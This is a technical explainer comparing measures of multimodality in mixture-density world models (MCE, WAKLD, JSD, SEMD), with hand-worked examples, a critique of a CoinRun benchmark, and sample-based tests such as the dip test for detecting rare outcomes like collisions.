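**Self earth mover's distance (SEMD)** comes from Makansi and colleagues, who used it to show how multimodal their predicted mixtures were. It uses the earth mover's distance (EMD) to compare the primary mode, which is the component with the largest weight, with the rest of the mixture. The published description doesn't make clear exactly how to do this comparison, and the choice matters a great deal for rare outcomes.

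### Four mixtures worked by hand

The object that lands near −1 or +1 gives an even split between two branches. Three variants of it show what the measures respond to:

- **Duplicate:** both components are the same Gaussian.
- **Merged pair:** the means are −0.1 and +0.1, close enough for the two bell curves to join into one peak.
- **Rare branch:** the means are −1 and +1 again, but the weights are 0.95 and 0.05.

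The standard deviation is 0.1 throughout.

| | Peaks | MCE | WAKLD | JSD | SEMD, weighted by mass | SEMD, unweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even split | 2 | 1 | 100 | 0.69 | 1 | 2 |
| Duplicate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Rare branch | 2 | 0.29 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 2 |

MCE depends only on the weights, so it is 1 for every mixture with two equal weights. For the rare branch, the entropy of the weights is −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.199, and dividing by ln 2 = 0.693 gives an MCE of 0.29.

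For WAKLD, the even split has means 2 apart, so each divergence is 4/0.02 = 200. A component's divergence from itself is zero, which leaves two terms. Their combined weight is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so WAKLD is 100. The merged pair has means 0.2 apart, a divergence of 0.04/0.02 = 2 and a WAKLD of 1. In the rare branch the divergence is again 200, but the combined weight is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so WAKLD is 19.

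Each component has an entropy of −0.884 by the exact formula, and JSD is the mixture's entropy minus this value. In the even split, the mixture has an entropy of −0.19, so JSD is 0.69, or ln 2. In the merged pair, the mixture has an entropy of −0.547 by numerical integration, so JSD is 0.337. In the rare branch, JSD is 0.199, which is the entropy of the mixture weights.

Sedlmeier and colleagues themselves pointed out that MCE fails on the duplicate. Two identical components make a single bell curve, yet MCE takes its highest possible value. They designed WAKLD to correct this, and it does, as do JSD and SEMD. The merged pair is less clear-cut because it has only one peak, but WAKLD, JSD and SEMD all remain above zero.

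The measures in the table also rank the mixtures differently. WAKLD is 19 times as high for the rare branch as for the merged pair, but JSD is higher for the merged pair, even though the merged pair has one peak and the rare branch has two peaks twenty standard deviations apart. A monitor with a JSD threshold low enough to flag the rare branch would therefore also flag the merged pair.

### Two readings of SEMD

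Makansi and colleagues describe SEMD as "the distance between all secondary modes and the primary (MAP) mode", and then explain it as "the EMD to convert a multimodal into a unimodal distribution". Sedlmeier and colleagues likewise begin with the distances between the largest component and each of the others, and add that this in effect measures the work of turning the mixture into the primary mode. The two halves of each description give different quantities. If m is the component with the largest weight, they are

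mass-weighted SEMD = EMD(p, pₘ)

unweighted SEMD = Σ EMD(pₖ, pₘ), summed over all k other than m

The mass-weighted version leaves the probability already in the primary mode in place and moves only the rest. With two components, the result equals the minor component's weight times the distance between the components. The even split moves a probability of 0.5 over a distance of 2, which gives 1, and the rare branch moves 0.05 over the same distance, which gives 0.1. The unweighted version gives each component a total probability of 1, so the result is 2 in both cases.

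The documentation for the code that Makansi and colleagues released does not resolve the question. According to the README of lmb-freiburg's *Multimodal Future Prediction*, the code computes SEMD with a fast wavelet approximation of the earth mover's distance. This approximation compares two histograms, but the README does not specify which two. The name SEMD more naturally means "the work needed to turn a mixture into its dominant component alone," which corresponds to the mass-weighted version.

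Suppose the minor branch of the rare-branch mixture is a collision and the even split is a harmless choice between two lanes. The mass-weighted SEMD is ten times as high for the lanes as for the collision. MCE, WAKLD and JSD also fall as the minor branch gets rarer, though less steeply. At a collision probability of 0.01, MCE is 0.08, WAKLD is 4, JSD is 0.06 and mass-weighted SEMD is 0.02. For any of these measures, a single threshold low enough to stop the car for a one-in-a-hundred collision would also stop it for harmless decisions.

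The unweighted SEMD avoids this problem because it stays at 2 however rare the collision is, even at a weight of one in a billion. But a trained network often has components that it hardly uses, and the training data does not constrain their means. If one of these were far from the others, it would trigger an alarm in every state. A designer could ignore components below a minimum weight, but that minimum would also determine how rare a danger the monitor may overlook.

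None of the four measures depends on what happens in a branch, so each gives the same value whether the barrier is at +1, at −1 or nowhere.

### JSD as information about the component

Some of the differences in the table follow from general inequalities. Suppose the model generates an outcome Y in two steps, by first picking a component C according to the weights and then drawing Y from that component. The entropy of Y is H(p), and its average entropy once C is known is Σₖ πₖ H(pₖ). The difference between them is the mutual information of Y and C, so

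JSD = H(Y) − H(Y | C) = H(C) − H(C | Y)

JSD is thus how much an observer learns, on average, about which component produced the outcome by seeing that outcome. In the even split, the observer can identify the component with almost no error and so learns practically the full ln 2, or 0.69. In the duplicate, the observer learns nothing about the component. In the merged pair, an object at +0.1 came from the right-hand component with probability only 0.88, and the observer learns 0.34 of the possible 0.69 on average.

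The uncertainty left over, H(C | Y), cannot be negative. JSD therefore cannot exceed H(C), the entropy of the weights, a bound that also follows from the entropy inequalities in Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*. Since MCE is the same entropy divided by ln K, the bound connects the two measures:

0 ≤ JSD ≤ H(π) = MCE × ln K

JSD reaches its maximum, H(π), when the components do not overlap. In the even split and the rare branch, it equals H(π) to many decimal places. In such cases JSD and MCE differ only by a constant factor, and moving the components further apart changes neither. The difference between H(π) and JSD measures overlap, and it is 0.69 in the duplicate and 0.36 in the merged pair.

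JSD also cannot exceed WAKLD. Writing out the entropies gives

JSD = Σᵢ πᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p)

so JSD compares each component with the whole mixture, while WAKLD compares it with each of the other components and averages the results. The function −ln is convex, which means that −ln of an average is at most the average of −ln. Applied to p = Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ, this gives

KL(pᵢ ‖ p) ≤ Σⱼ πⱼ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

Multiplying by πᵢ and summing over i gives JSD ≤ WAKLD. The inequality can be very loose, as when JSD is 0.69 and WAKLD is 100. This happens because the mixture p contains pᵢ with weight πᵢ, so the ratio pᵢ/p cannot exceed 1/πᵢ, while the ratio of one component to another has no such limit.

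### Estimating JSD

Kolchinsky and Tracey explain that the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians, unlike that of a single Gaussian, has no exact formula. JSD therefore has to be computed numerically. In one dimension, a computer can approximate the integral by summing over a fine grid. In a latent space with dozens of dimensions, it has to sample. It repeatedly picks a component k according to the weights, draws an outcome y from that component, and records ln(pₖ(y)/p(y)), then averages the recorded values.

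Kolchinsky and Tracey used 2,000 draws for each of their reference values on Gaussian mixtures. For the merged pair, that many draws would give a standard error of about 0.013, which is small enough to distinguish 0.34 from 0.20. Each draw requires the density under every component, so a five-component mixture needs 10,000 density calculations per prediction, and a planner may need a prediction for each of many candidate actions.

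Kolchinsky and Tracey also provide bounds that need no sampling. Subtracting the average component entropy from their bounds on the mixture's entropy turns them into bounds on JSD, which have the form

−Σᵢ πᵢ ln Σⱼ πⱼ exp(−D(pᵢ, pⱼ))

With the Kullback-Leibler divergence as D, the formula gives an upper bound. With the Bhattacharyya distance, which depends on how much two densities overlap, it gives a lower bound. For Gaussians of equal width, the Bhattacharyya distance is a quarter of the divergence. The bounds for the merged pair are therefore 0.22 and 0.57, and the true value is 0.34. For the even split, both bounds are 0.69. In experiments with mixtures of 100 Gaussians, Kolchinsky and Tracey also found that the bounds were tight when the components overlapped almost completely or were far apart, and loosest in between. Precision matters most for a monitor in that middle range, where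 two components are about to separate into two outcomes.

The upper bound uses the same pairwise divergences as WAKLD but never exceeds the entropy of the weights. A designer who likes WAKLD for its exact formula could use this bound instead to avoid WAKLD's extreme values.

### Narrow components, rescaled latents and spare components

WAKLD has no upper limit. For two Gaussians of equal width, it simplifies to

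WAKLD = π₁π₂ (μ₁ − μ₂)²/σ²

If the standard deviation in the even split shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, WAKLD rises from 100 to 10,000, while the other measures don't change. The object is still equally likely to land in either of two places, but each landing is predicted more precisely. WAKLD will also rise as a network becomes more confident during training, so a threshold chosen halfway through training may be useless at the end. Setting a minimum standard deviation, as Huang does in MDN-VJEPA, limits this effect but makes WAKLD depend on the minimum chosen.

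SEMD is a distance in latent space, so it depends on that space's scale. If an encoder produced latent states ten times as large and the decoder divided them by ten, the world model would predict the same frames, but every SEMD value would be ten times as high. MCE, WAKLD and JSD would not change. An SEMD threshold therefore does not carry over from one trained encoder to another.

This sensitivity to scale can also be useful. If an object lands at −0.01 or +0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.001, WAKLD is still 100 and JSD is still 0.69, as in the even split, but the mass-weighted SEMD drops from 1 to 0.01. The two landing places are now a hundred times closer together, and the choice between them may not matter. The drop is therefore sensible when the state consists of physical positions, as with the cars and pedestrians of Makansi and colleagues, but distance in a learned latent space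 has no fixed relation to distance on the road.

MCE has a similar weakness because it depends on the number of components. Sedlmeier and colleagues divide by ln K so that networks with different numbers of components can be compared. But if a network puts half of its weight on each of two components and leaves the others unused, MCE is 1 with two components, 0.43 with five and 0.18 with 50, even though the prediction is the same.

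SEMD can also change when the predicted distribution does not. For example, a mixture with weight 0.6 at −1 and 0.4 at +1 has its primary mode at −1, and moving the other 0.4 over a distance of 2 gives a mass-weighted SEMD of 0.8. If the network instead represents the mode at −1 with two identical components of weight 0.3, the distribution is the same, but the component at +1 now has the largest weight and SEMD rises to 1.2. WAKLD and JSD do not change when a component splits into identical copies.

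### Components and modes

All four measures are computed from the mixture's components, but multimodality depends on the peaks of its density, and the number of components often differs from the number of peaks. For example, a mixture of two Gaussians with equal weights and the same standard deviation σ has two peaks only if their means are more than 2σ apart. If m is half the distance between the means, the curvature of the density at the midpoint has the same sign as m²/σ² − 1, so the midpoint is a dip between two peaks when m is greater than σ and the top of a single peak otherwise. The merged pair is exactly at this limit and has a broad, flat top.

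When the weights are unequal, the means must be farther apart to produce two peaks. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the second peak appears only when the means are about 3.6 standard deviations apart. At three standard deviations, the rare component forms just a bulge on the side of the main peak. If that component represents a collision, a monitor that counts peaks would miss a 5% chance of one.

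Larger mixtures can also have fewer modes than components. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) gives an example of five Gaussians spaced 2.5 standard deviations apart, weighted 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The density has three modes, and 1,000 draws from it look like a single cluster.

A mixture can also have more modes than components, but only in two or more dimensions. On a line, a mixture of K Gaussians has at most K modes, even if their widths differ, according to *On Mixtures of Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Densities* (2026). In a plane, two elongated components can cross and produce a third peak where their tails overlap. For example, one component might be centred at (0, 0) with variances of 1 horizontally and 0.05 vertically, and the other at (1, 1) with the variances swapped. With equal weights, the mixture has a peak near each centre and a third near (1, 0) that is about a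 quarter higher than the other two. A planner that treated the two means as the only possible outcomes would miss the most probable point.

Ray and Ren showed in 2012 that a mixture of two Gaussians in d dimensions can have up to d + 1 modes, as Nguyen (2026) recounts in *Bounds on the Number of Modes of a Gaussian Mixture Density*. Nguyen also proves that a mixture of K Gaussians can have at least d + K − 1. A mixture of five Gaussians over the 64-number latent state that Sedlmeier and colleagues used could therefore have 68 modes or more. Such mixtures are special constructions, and nothing suggests that trained world models produce them often. The excess of modes over components is much smaller for three components with the same covariance. They can have four modes, and Okahara (2026) proved in *Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Components Have at Most Four Modes* that they cannot have more.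 The best earlier upper bound was eight.

A difference in width alone can raise all four measures. Suppose two equally weighted components have the same mean in a 64-dimensional latent space, and one has twice the standard deviation of the other in every direction. The mixture has a single peak, at the shared mean. But the divergences add up over the 64 directions, so WAKLD is 18, almost as high as for the rare branch. JSD is very close to its maximum of 0.69, because an outcome's distance from the centre almost always identifies its component. MCE is 1, and SEMD is above zero. With any of these measures, we would mistake the model's uncertainty about how noisy the next state will be for multimodality.

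One remedy is to group the components by peak before measuring. Nguyen describes modal clustering, a family of methods that assign two points to the same cluster if climbing uphill on the density from each leads to the same peak. A monitor could draw samples from the mixture, move each one uphill to its peak, and compute the entropy of the shares that end up at each peak. The result would be zero for the duplicate, the merged pair and the two components of different width, and 0.69 for the even split. It would still be only 0.20 for the rare branch, and the method would count the collision in the bulge as part of the main peak.

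The number of peaks in a predicted distribution depends on the coordinates used to describe the future. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 has one peak. If an encoder passes the same quantity through the logistic function, which maps all numbers into the range from 0 to 1, the resulting density has two peaks, one near each end. Peaks in a latent space are thus partly a product of the encoder, and only decoding them can show whether they correspond to different events. Unlike the number of peaks, JSD and WAKLD do not change under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

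### SEMD as a check for mode collapse

Makansi and colleagues introduced SEMD to compare trained models, not to raise alarms. On the campus drone footage in the Stanford Drone Dataset, the average SEMD was 2.36 for the plain mixture density network and 4.35 for the two-stage method. They conclude that the plain network suffered from mode collapse and that their method avoided it. Their examples support this, since the plain network concentrates its predictions where the two-stage method spreads them over several routes. Both figures come from the wavelet approximation on real footage, so they can be compared with each other but not with the values worked out by hand above.

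They warn that SEMD is "only sensible as a secondary metric" beside the negative log-likelihood. In the even split, a model that wrongly places its components at −2 and +2 looks more multimodal, with the mass-weighted SEMD doubling from 1 to 2 and WAKLD rising from 100 to 400. But its average negative log-likelihood worsens by 50 nats, from −0.19 to 49.81, because every real outcome is now ten standard deviations from the nearest component. On the drone footage, the two-stage method had both the better likelihood and the higher SEMD, so mode collapse is a reasonable explanation for the plain network's lower SEMD.

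The likelihood is a weaker safeguard against false outcomes that the model considers unlikely. A model that moves 5% of the probability from the correct branches to an outcome that never happens loses only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, on average. SEMD can still rise considerably if the false outcome is far from the real ones. The 0.38 nat gap between the two models therefore doesn't rule out that some of the additional modes are false.

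SEMD also requires a mixture. In *RegFlow*, Zięba, Przewięźlikowski and colleagues (2020) predicted future positions with a continuous normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one. A flow has no components to compare, so they replaced SEMD with DiversityEMD, the earth mover's distance between samples from the prediction and samples from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. On the drone footage, DiversityEMD was 1.54 for their model and 0.45 for the two-stage method. Their model also had the better negative log-likelihood, 8.94 against 9.33. DiversityEMD measures any departure from a Gaussian, so a lopsided distribution with one peak also scores above zero.

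## The CoinRun test of the four measures

Mixtures worked by hand have branches that are known in advance, but a trained network has to find them. A measure is useful to a monitor only if it works on the mixture the network has learned. Sedlmeier and colleagues tested the measures on learned mixtures, first for a curve with one input and one output, and then for the platform game CoinRun.

### The inverse sine wave

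To make the curve, Sedlmeier and colleagues took 3,000 evenly spaced values t between −10 and 10, computed t + 7 sin(0.7t) for each, and added noise from a standard normal distribution. The network receives the noisy value as its input x and has to predict the t that produced it. Because t + 7 sin(0.7t) rises and falls as t increases, several values of t can produce the same x.

The formula gives one possible output for inputs more than about 9.4 from zero, and three for nearly all inputs in between. Within 0.4 of zero, the noise-free curve has five outputs, but the noise nearly merges the outer four into two broad clusters. The three outcomes are farthest apart near x = 0, where they lie at about −6.4, 0 and 6.4.

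Sedlmeier and colleagues trained a three-layer mixture density network with five components on these points. Random starting weights lead to different fits, so they repeated the training 50 times and averaged each measure over the runs. All four averages fall towards zero where only one outcome exists, because one component has nearly all the mixture weight there. All four are highest near x = 0.

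The number of outcomes cannot explain that peak, since there are already three at x = 5. WAKLD and SEMD probably peak because the outcomes move farther apart. MCE ignores distance, so its peak must come from the weights. The two outer clusters are broad near x = 0, and the network may use more than one component for each.

### Hiding the action

Sedlmeier and colleagues knew of no environment for benchmarking multimodality in deep reinforcement learning, so they made one from CoinRun, a deterministic two-dimensional platform game. They collected 100,000 colour frames of 64 by 64 pixels by running a random policy. A variational autoencoder compressed each frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent network then took sequences of 20 compressed frames, with their actions, and predicted the next compressed frame as a mixture distribution. These two networks are the vision and memory parts of Ha and Schmidhuber's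 design, without the controller.

To make a transition multimodal, they replaced the action with an invalid value, which they call masking. If q(a) is the probability that the random policy picks action a, the correct prediction for a masked step is

P(s′ | s, masked) = Σₐ q(a) P(s′ | s, a)

The game is deterministic, so each term on the right puts all its probability on one next state. When the character runs right, for example, the scenery shifts left by a fixed number of pixels. The researchers masked the action in the first half of the time steps and left it visible in the second half. When the action is masked, the network cannot predict whether the scenery will shift left, shift right or stay put, and the four actions (left, right, jump and nothing) give up to four possible next states. The researchers therefore know which transitions have several outcomes without inspecting any frames.

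Transitions that the benchmark labels multimodal have at most four outcomes, and some may have fewer, or only one. A character standing against a wall may end up in the same place whether the policy picks "right" or "nothing", and some actions may make no difference during a jump, which lasts 20 time steps.

### Results from 130 models

Sedlmeier and colleagues tested 13 different component counts between 2 and 50. They trained ten networks for each count, 130 in total, and averaged each measure over the ten.

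| | Number of components at which the masked average is reliably higher | Gap between the two averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCE | All values tested | Roughly constant above 10 |
| JSD | All values tested | Grows with the number of components |
| WAKLD | More than 6 | Grows with the number of components |
| SEMD | More than 5 | Fluctuates strongly below 10 |

They conclude that JSD separates the two kinds of transition most consistently and that all four measures work better with more components. They also warn that a detector based on WAKLD or SEMD is unreliable when the network has few components.

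JSD's gap may grow partly because JSD and MCE are scaled differently. MCE is the entropy of the weights divided by ln K, so if the gap in MCE stays constant, the gap in the undivided entropy grows in proportion to ln K, or by a factor of 1.7 between 10 and 50 components. JSD nearly equals the undivided entropy when the components barely overlap, which is likely in a 64-dimensional space because small differences add up across dimensions. JSD and MCE may therefore have detected much the same thing.

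Sedlmeier and colleagues don't explain how they estimated JSD, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

They also do not explain why WAKLD fails with few components. Perhaps the network's components are narrower when it sees the action. WAKLD rises as components narrow, so two slightly different components could give a single outcome a high score.

### From averages to a detector

A monitor has to judge one state at a time, and averages over ten networks do not show how often it would be wrong. For example, a measure might average 0.3 when the action is visible and 0.5 when it is masked. If individual states were normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold of 0.4 would misclassify 31% of the states in each group. Sedlmeier and colleagues report neither a threshold nor an error rate for individual states. They acknowledge that they have not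 yet built the detector, and name a classifier as their next step.

They also say that training a policy was not their aim. The experiment therefore does not measure any safety outcome, such as whether the character dies less often when a monitor intervenes, and the masked transitions were not chosen because they were dangerous.

Sedlmeier and colleagues do not discuss several other problems caused by how they built the data. One is that the invalid action value marks every multimodal transition, so a network could learn to spread its weights whenever that value appears, without learning where the four next states are. In driving, no such input value marks another driver's hidden intention. They could have tested whether the network had learned the four states by running the game with each of the four actions and comparing the real next frames with the decoded components, but they report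 no such comparison.

It is also unclear whether the network's training included the invalid value. If it did not, the network was responding to unfamiliar input on masked steps, and high values of the measures would be weak evidence about the four possible outcomes.

The position of the masked steps may also affect the results. The "first half" could mean the first ten steps of each 20-step sequence or the first half of the whole dataset. If it means the first ten steps, the recurrent network has seen fewer frames whenever the action is masked and may be less certain for that reason alone. Masking steps at random positions would remove this problem. Including masked steps in which all four actions lead to the same frame would show whether the measures react to the invalid value itself.

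The experiment also lacks a condition in which the next state is noisy but its distribution has only one peak. Masking the action increases both the overall uncertainty and the number of outcomes, so plain variance, which does not measure the number of modes, might have separated the two halves equally well. Sedlmeier and colleagues did not include it for comparison.

Some transitions with a visible action may also be multimodal, given what the network sees. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) explains that a deterministic game can look random to a model that sees only the last few frames. In Kung Fu Master, the screen always looks the same once the player has beaten a group of opponents, but the next group varies. In CoinRun, running right reveals new scenery at the edge of the screen, and earlier frames may not determine what it looks like. This would raise the measures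 for the supposedly unimodal half and make the two halves harder to separate, so it does not explain the positive result.

The printed probabilities of the four actions are 0.15, 0.32, 0.30 and 0.50, which add up to 1.27. The error hardly affects the comparison between masked and visible actions, because all four actions remain possible either way. But readers can't check whether the network learned the right weights. The weight of "nothing", printed as 0.50, should be 0.39 if the four numbers are relative frequencies, or 0.23 if it is the only misprint.

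### The announced classifier and relatives of MCE

Sedlmeier and colleagues announced plans for a one-class classifier, which learns what ordinary cases look like and flags whatever differs from them. Sedlmeier had already published one, PEOC, with two of the same co-authors in 2020. It uses the entropy of an agent's policy to detect situations that the agent did not meet in training. The publication list on LMU Munich's page *Dr. Andreas Sedlmeier*, which runs to 2022, includes PEOC but no classifier for multimodal transitions. If the group did develop one, it is most likely to be in Sedlmeier's 2023 dissertation on uncertainty and perception in learning systems, *Modellierung von Unsicherheit und Wahrnehmung für Lernende Systeme*.

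Two 2026 papers, one by Huang and one by Song and colleagues, report an effective number of components, exp H(π), which equals K raised to the power of MCE. It is 1 when one component has all the weight and K when the weights are equal, which makes it easier to interpret than MCE. But it has the same weakness, because it counts two identical components as two.

Song and colleagues correct for this in their driving experiments by merging predicted paths that end within a metre of each other. Their six-branch model had an effective number of 5.80 before merging and 5.36 after, so few of its branches were duplicates. The mixture density network they trained for comparison had an effective number of 3.82 after merging. For latent states, they use a second version, the inverse of the probability that two randomly drawn branches lie within a small distance of each other. This equals 1 if all the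 branches are the same, whatever their weights.

### Benchmarks with random transitions

Newer benchmarks have random transitions, so they do not need a masked action. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) modifies four Atari games to add different kinds of uncertainty. In its version of Breakout, a ball that hits a block has a 15% chance of bouncing back without destroying it. Both outcomes and their probabilities are known, and nothing in the input indicates that the transition is random.

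Two world-model agents, DreamerV3 and the transformer-based STORM, trained for 100,000 steps with three seeds each. With random events, performance in Breakout fell to 15% of its level in the ordinary game. The difference between the real and predicted variance was 300 for DreamerV3 and 325 for STORM, compared with 1.25 and 1.32 in the ordinary game. These figures show that the models were overconfident, but not whether they had lost a mode, because a model would underestimate the variance either by leaving out the rare bounce or by giving it too low a probability.

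*OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, includes a maze with teleporters. As *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes it, entering a "black hole" sends the agent to a "white hole" chosen at random, and one of the white holes is a dead end. The maze therefore penalises agents that count on a lucky exit. *OGBench* reports results for six methods with a point-shaped agent trained on short recorded paths. In a giant maze without teleporters, one method reached the goal 50% of the time and the other five never did. In the teleport maze, that same method succeeded 9% of the time, while the best of the others succeeded 44% of the time. The mazes also differ in size and layout, so the teleporters may not account for the whole reversal. Researchers still use the teleport maze to test random transitions,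 for example in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Song and colleagues also used the mazes to test the models' predictions of the next state. They built a graph from each model's predicted transitions and checked it for verified routes. In the teleport maze, they found such routes in 19.2% of cases for their branching model, 3.9% for a mixture density network and 3.5% for a model with a single prediction. Across the mazes, only 14% to 21% of the mixture network's predicted transitions were correct, compared with 49% to 56% for the branching model. If most of a network's predicted transitions are impossible, a high score on any of the four measures may come from outcomes that cannot happen.

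Huang's first experiment is the cleanest test because it specifies the true distribution exactly. The input is a random point in a square, and the next state is drawn from one of two Gaussian branches. The input sets the probability of each branch but does not determine which one occurs. The branches are centred a distance δ on either side of a shared midpoint, and each has a standard deviation of 0.12. Two equally likely branches therefore form separate peaks only when δ is above 0.12.

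Huang varied δ and compared a two-component mixture network with a single-Gaussian network of nearly the same size. At δ = 0.05 and 0.10, where the branches merge into one peak, the Gaussian was at least as accurate. At δ = 0.25, the Gaussian's energy distance to the true distribution was 0.0069, against 0.0011 for the mixture. At δ = 1.25, the distances were 0.1913 and 0.0022, and the mixture's branch probabilities were off by about 0.01 on average.

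This design could expose errors that the CoinRun test cannot, such as MCE's failure to distinguish merged branches from separate ones. It also covers a range of separations, so it could show how far apart two outcomes must be before a measure starts to signal both, which a comparison of known and hidden actions cannot show.

Huang's second experiment adds danger by having a simulated robot choose an action near an obstacle. The robot's 12-step path may then go above or below the obstacle at random. The simulator supplies the true probability of failure for each action, so Huang could check the predicted risk against it. The mixture network's estimates were off by 0.034 on average, compared with 0.350 for a single Gaussian of matching size. Estimates from the simulator's own samples were off by 0.021, so most of the mixture network's error may be due to sampling.

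## Measuring multimodality from samples and discrete codes

MCE, WAKLD, JSD and SEMD all need a mixture's weights, and three of them also need its components. A diffusion model outputs neither, so a monitor has to infer from samples whether the predicted futures fall into groups. Other models predict discrete codes or a short list of weighted futures, and these outputs need different measures.

### The dip test, step by step

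When each sample is a single number, such as a car's distance from a barrier, statisticians can test for more than one peak. A widely used test comes from *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985). It uses the cumulative distribution function F(x), which is the share of samples at or below x. For a distribution with one peak, F gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test has three steps:

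1. Sort the n samples and draw F as a staircase that rises by 1/n at each sample.
2. Among all the curves that get steeper up to some point and flatter after it, find the one that stays closest to the staircase. The largest vertical distance between the two is the dip.
3. Draw many sets of n samples from a uniform distribution and compute their dips. If the observed dip is larger than 95% of these, reject the hypothesis of a single peak at the 5% level.

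Hartigan and Hartigan use the uniform distribution because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked distribution hardest to distinguish from a distribution with several peaks.

Without scatter, the staircase for the object that lands at −1 or +1 with equal probability jumps from 0 to 0.5 at −1 and from 0.5 to 1 at +1. A one-peaked curve can jump only at its peak, so it can match only one of these jumps. It must be continuous at the other, where the closest fit passes through the middle of the jump, 0.25 from the top and the bottom. The dip is therefore 0.25. MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic; Handout I* (2015) proves that this is the largest possible value. With the scatter of 0.1, the dip falls to about 0.19.

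By the same argument, a rare branch produces only a small dip. If the smaller of two tight clusters has a share w of the samples, the curve passes through the middle of a jump of height w, and the dip is w/2. A collision with a probability of 1% therefore produces a dip of 0.005.

A test's failure to reject a single peak is weak evidence that the distribution has only one. The manual for the standard software, *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality* (Maechler and Ringach, 2025), includes an example with 50 samples from each of two Gaussians three standard deviations apart. The true distribution has two peaks, but the test usually fails to reject a single peak.

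### How many samples a rare branch needs

Before any test can detect a branch, at least one sample has to land in it. The figure of about 300 samples for a 1% branch follows from the chance that n independent samples all miss it, which is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the branch at least once, n must satisfy

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The exact number is therefore 299 samples. A branch with a small probability p requires about 3/p samples, so a branch with a probability of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

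The dip test needs far more samples than that. MIT's *Dip Handout II* (2015) gives an approximate 5% threshold of 0.5459/√n − 0.3381/n, fitted to sample sizes between 500 and 5,000. Applying it a little outside that range gives these figures:

| Samples | Chance of seeing a 1% branch at least once | Dip needed at the 5% level | Share a tight cluster needs to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 0.051 | 10% |
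| 299 | 95% | 0.030 | 6% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.017 | 3.4% |
| 12,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.005 | 1% |

A set of 299 samples will probably include the collision, but the dip test will not detect a second peak. A monitor that can already recognize collisions should therefore just count them. If none of the 299 samples contains one, then with 95% confidence the model gives collisions a probability of about 1% or less.

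Running this many rollouts is practical for small models. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) ran 500 rollouts of DreamerV3 from the same starting state in simple control tasks. That many rollouts would include a 1% branch 99% of the time and a 0.1% branch 39% of the time. The paper averaged the rollouts or picked the best match, and did not look for groups. A planner that compares actions needs many more rollouts, since 299 for each of 100 candidate actions makes 29,900.

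### Counting peaks in a smoothed density

The dip test does not show how many peaks there are. To count them, one can build a kernel density estimate by placing a Gaussian on every sample and adding the Gaussians up. The count depends strongly on the width of the Gaussians, called the bandwidth. Very narrow Gaussians can turn every sample into a peak, and very wide ones merge everything into a single peak.

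In 1981, Silverman turned this weakness into a test based on the critical bandwidth, the smallest width at which the estimate has at most k peaks. If that width is unusually large, the data probably have more than k peaks.

Automatic choices of bandwidth can go badly wrong. In *critband*, Zhang and Wang (2026) drew 500 samples from two well-separated Gaussians with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. One common program, on its default setting, counted 772 peaks, while their own program counted two. They blame too little smoothing, but a sum of 500 Gaussians on a line has at most 500 peaks, so at least 272 of the 772 must be numerical errors.

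The classical tests also tend to miss real peaks. In the simulations in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2016), Silverman's test and the dip test with its uniform reference distribution were generally very conservative. A conservative test raises few false alarms but misses many second peaks, which is the worse error when the second peak may be a crash. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues got better results by drawing the comparison samples from a smoothed version of the data instead of a uniform distribution. More sensitive tests can find peaks that aren't real. One of the tests in *Using Spacing to Detect Multi-Modality* (2026), which uses the gaps between neighbouring values, found extra peaks in 10–20% of cases where the groups could not be separated.

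### Samples with many dimensions

The dip test needs values that can be sorted from low to high, and 64-dimensional latent states have no such order. Density estimates also fail, because a few hundred samples leave almost all of the latent space empty.

Running the dip test on samples projected onto a random line can miss multimodality in a high-dimensional space. Suppose two equally likely outcomes in a 64-dimensional space are eight standard deviations apart, so they hardly overlap. Projecting them onto a random line typically shrinks the distance between them by a factor of √64, to one standard deviation. Two peaks appear only when that distance exceeds two standard deviations, so about 95% of random lines show a single peak.

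Distances between samples preserve more of the separation. In the same example, a typical sample is about 11.3 standard deviations from the other members of its group and 13.9 from members of the other group. Each set of distances has a standard deviation of only about 0.9 in the same units, so their two peaks are nearly three of these smaller standard deviations apart. This is roughly the situation in Maechler and Ringach's example, where 100 samples were usually too few.

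*A Multivariate Unimodality Test Harnessing the Dip Statistic of Mahalanobis Distances* (Kolyvakis and Likas, 2023) introduces mud-pod, a test built on this idea. It randomly projects the samples, usually into fewer dimensions, picks one sample far from the centre as an "observer", and runs the dip test on the distances from the observer to the others. It does this 100 times with different projections. The more often the dip test rejects a single peak, the stronger the evidence for several peaks.

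They compared mud-pod with dip-dist, an older test that uses distances without projections, and with the folding test, which checks how much the variance drops when the data are folded around a point. Each experiment used 1,000 points and ten runs:

| Data | mud-pod | dip-dist | Folding test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One Gaussian in three dimensions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three Gaussians in three dimensions | 100% | 10% | 0% |
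| Handwritten digit 0, as pixels | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Handwritten digit 1, as pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All ten digits, as pixels | 100% | 0% | 100% |

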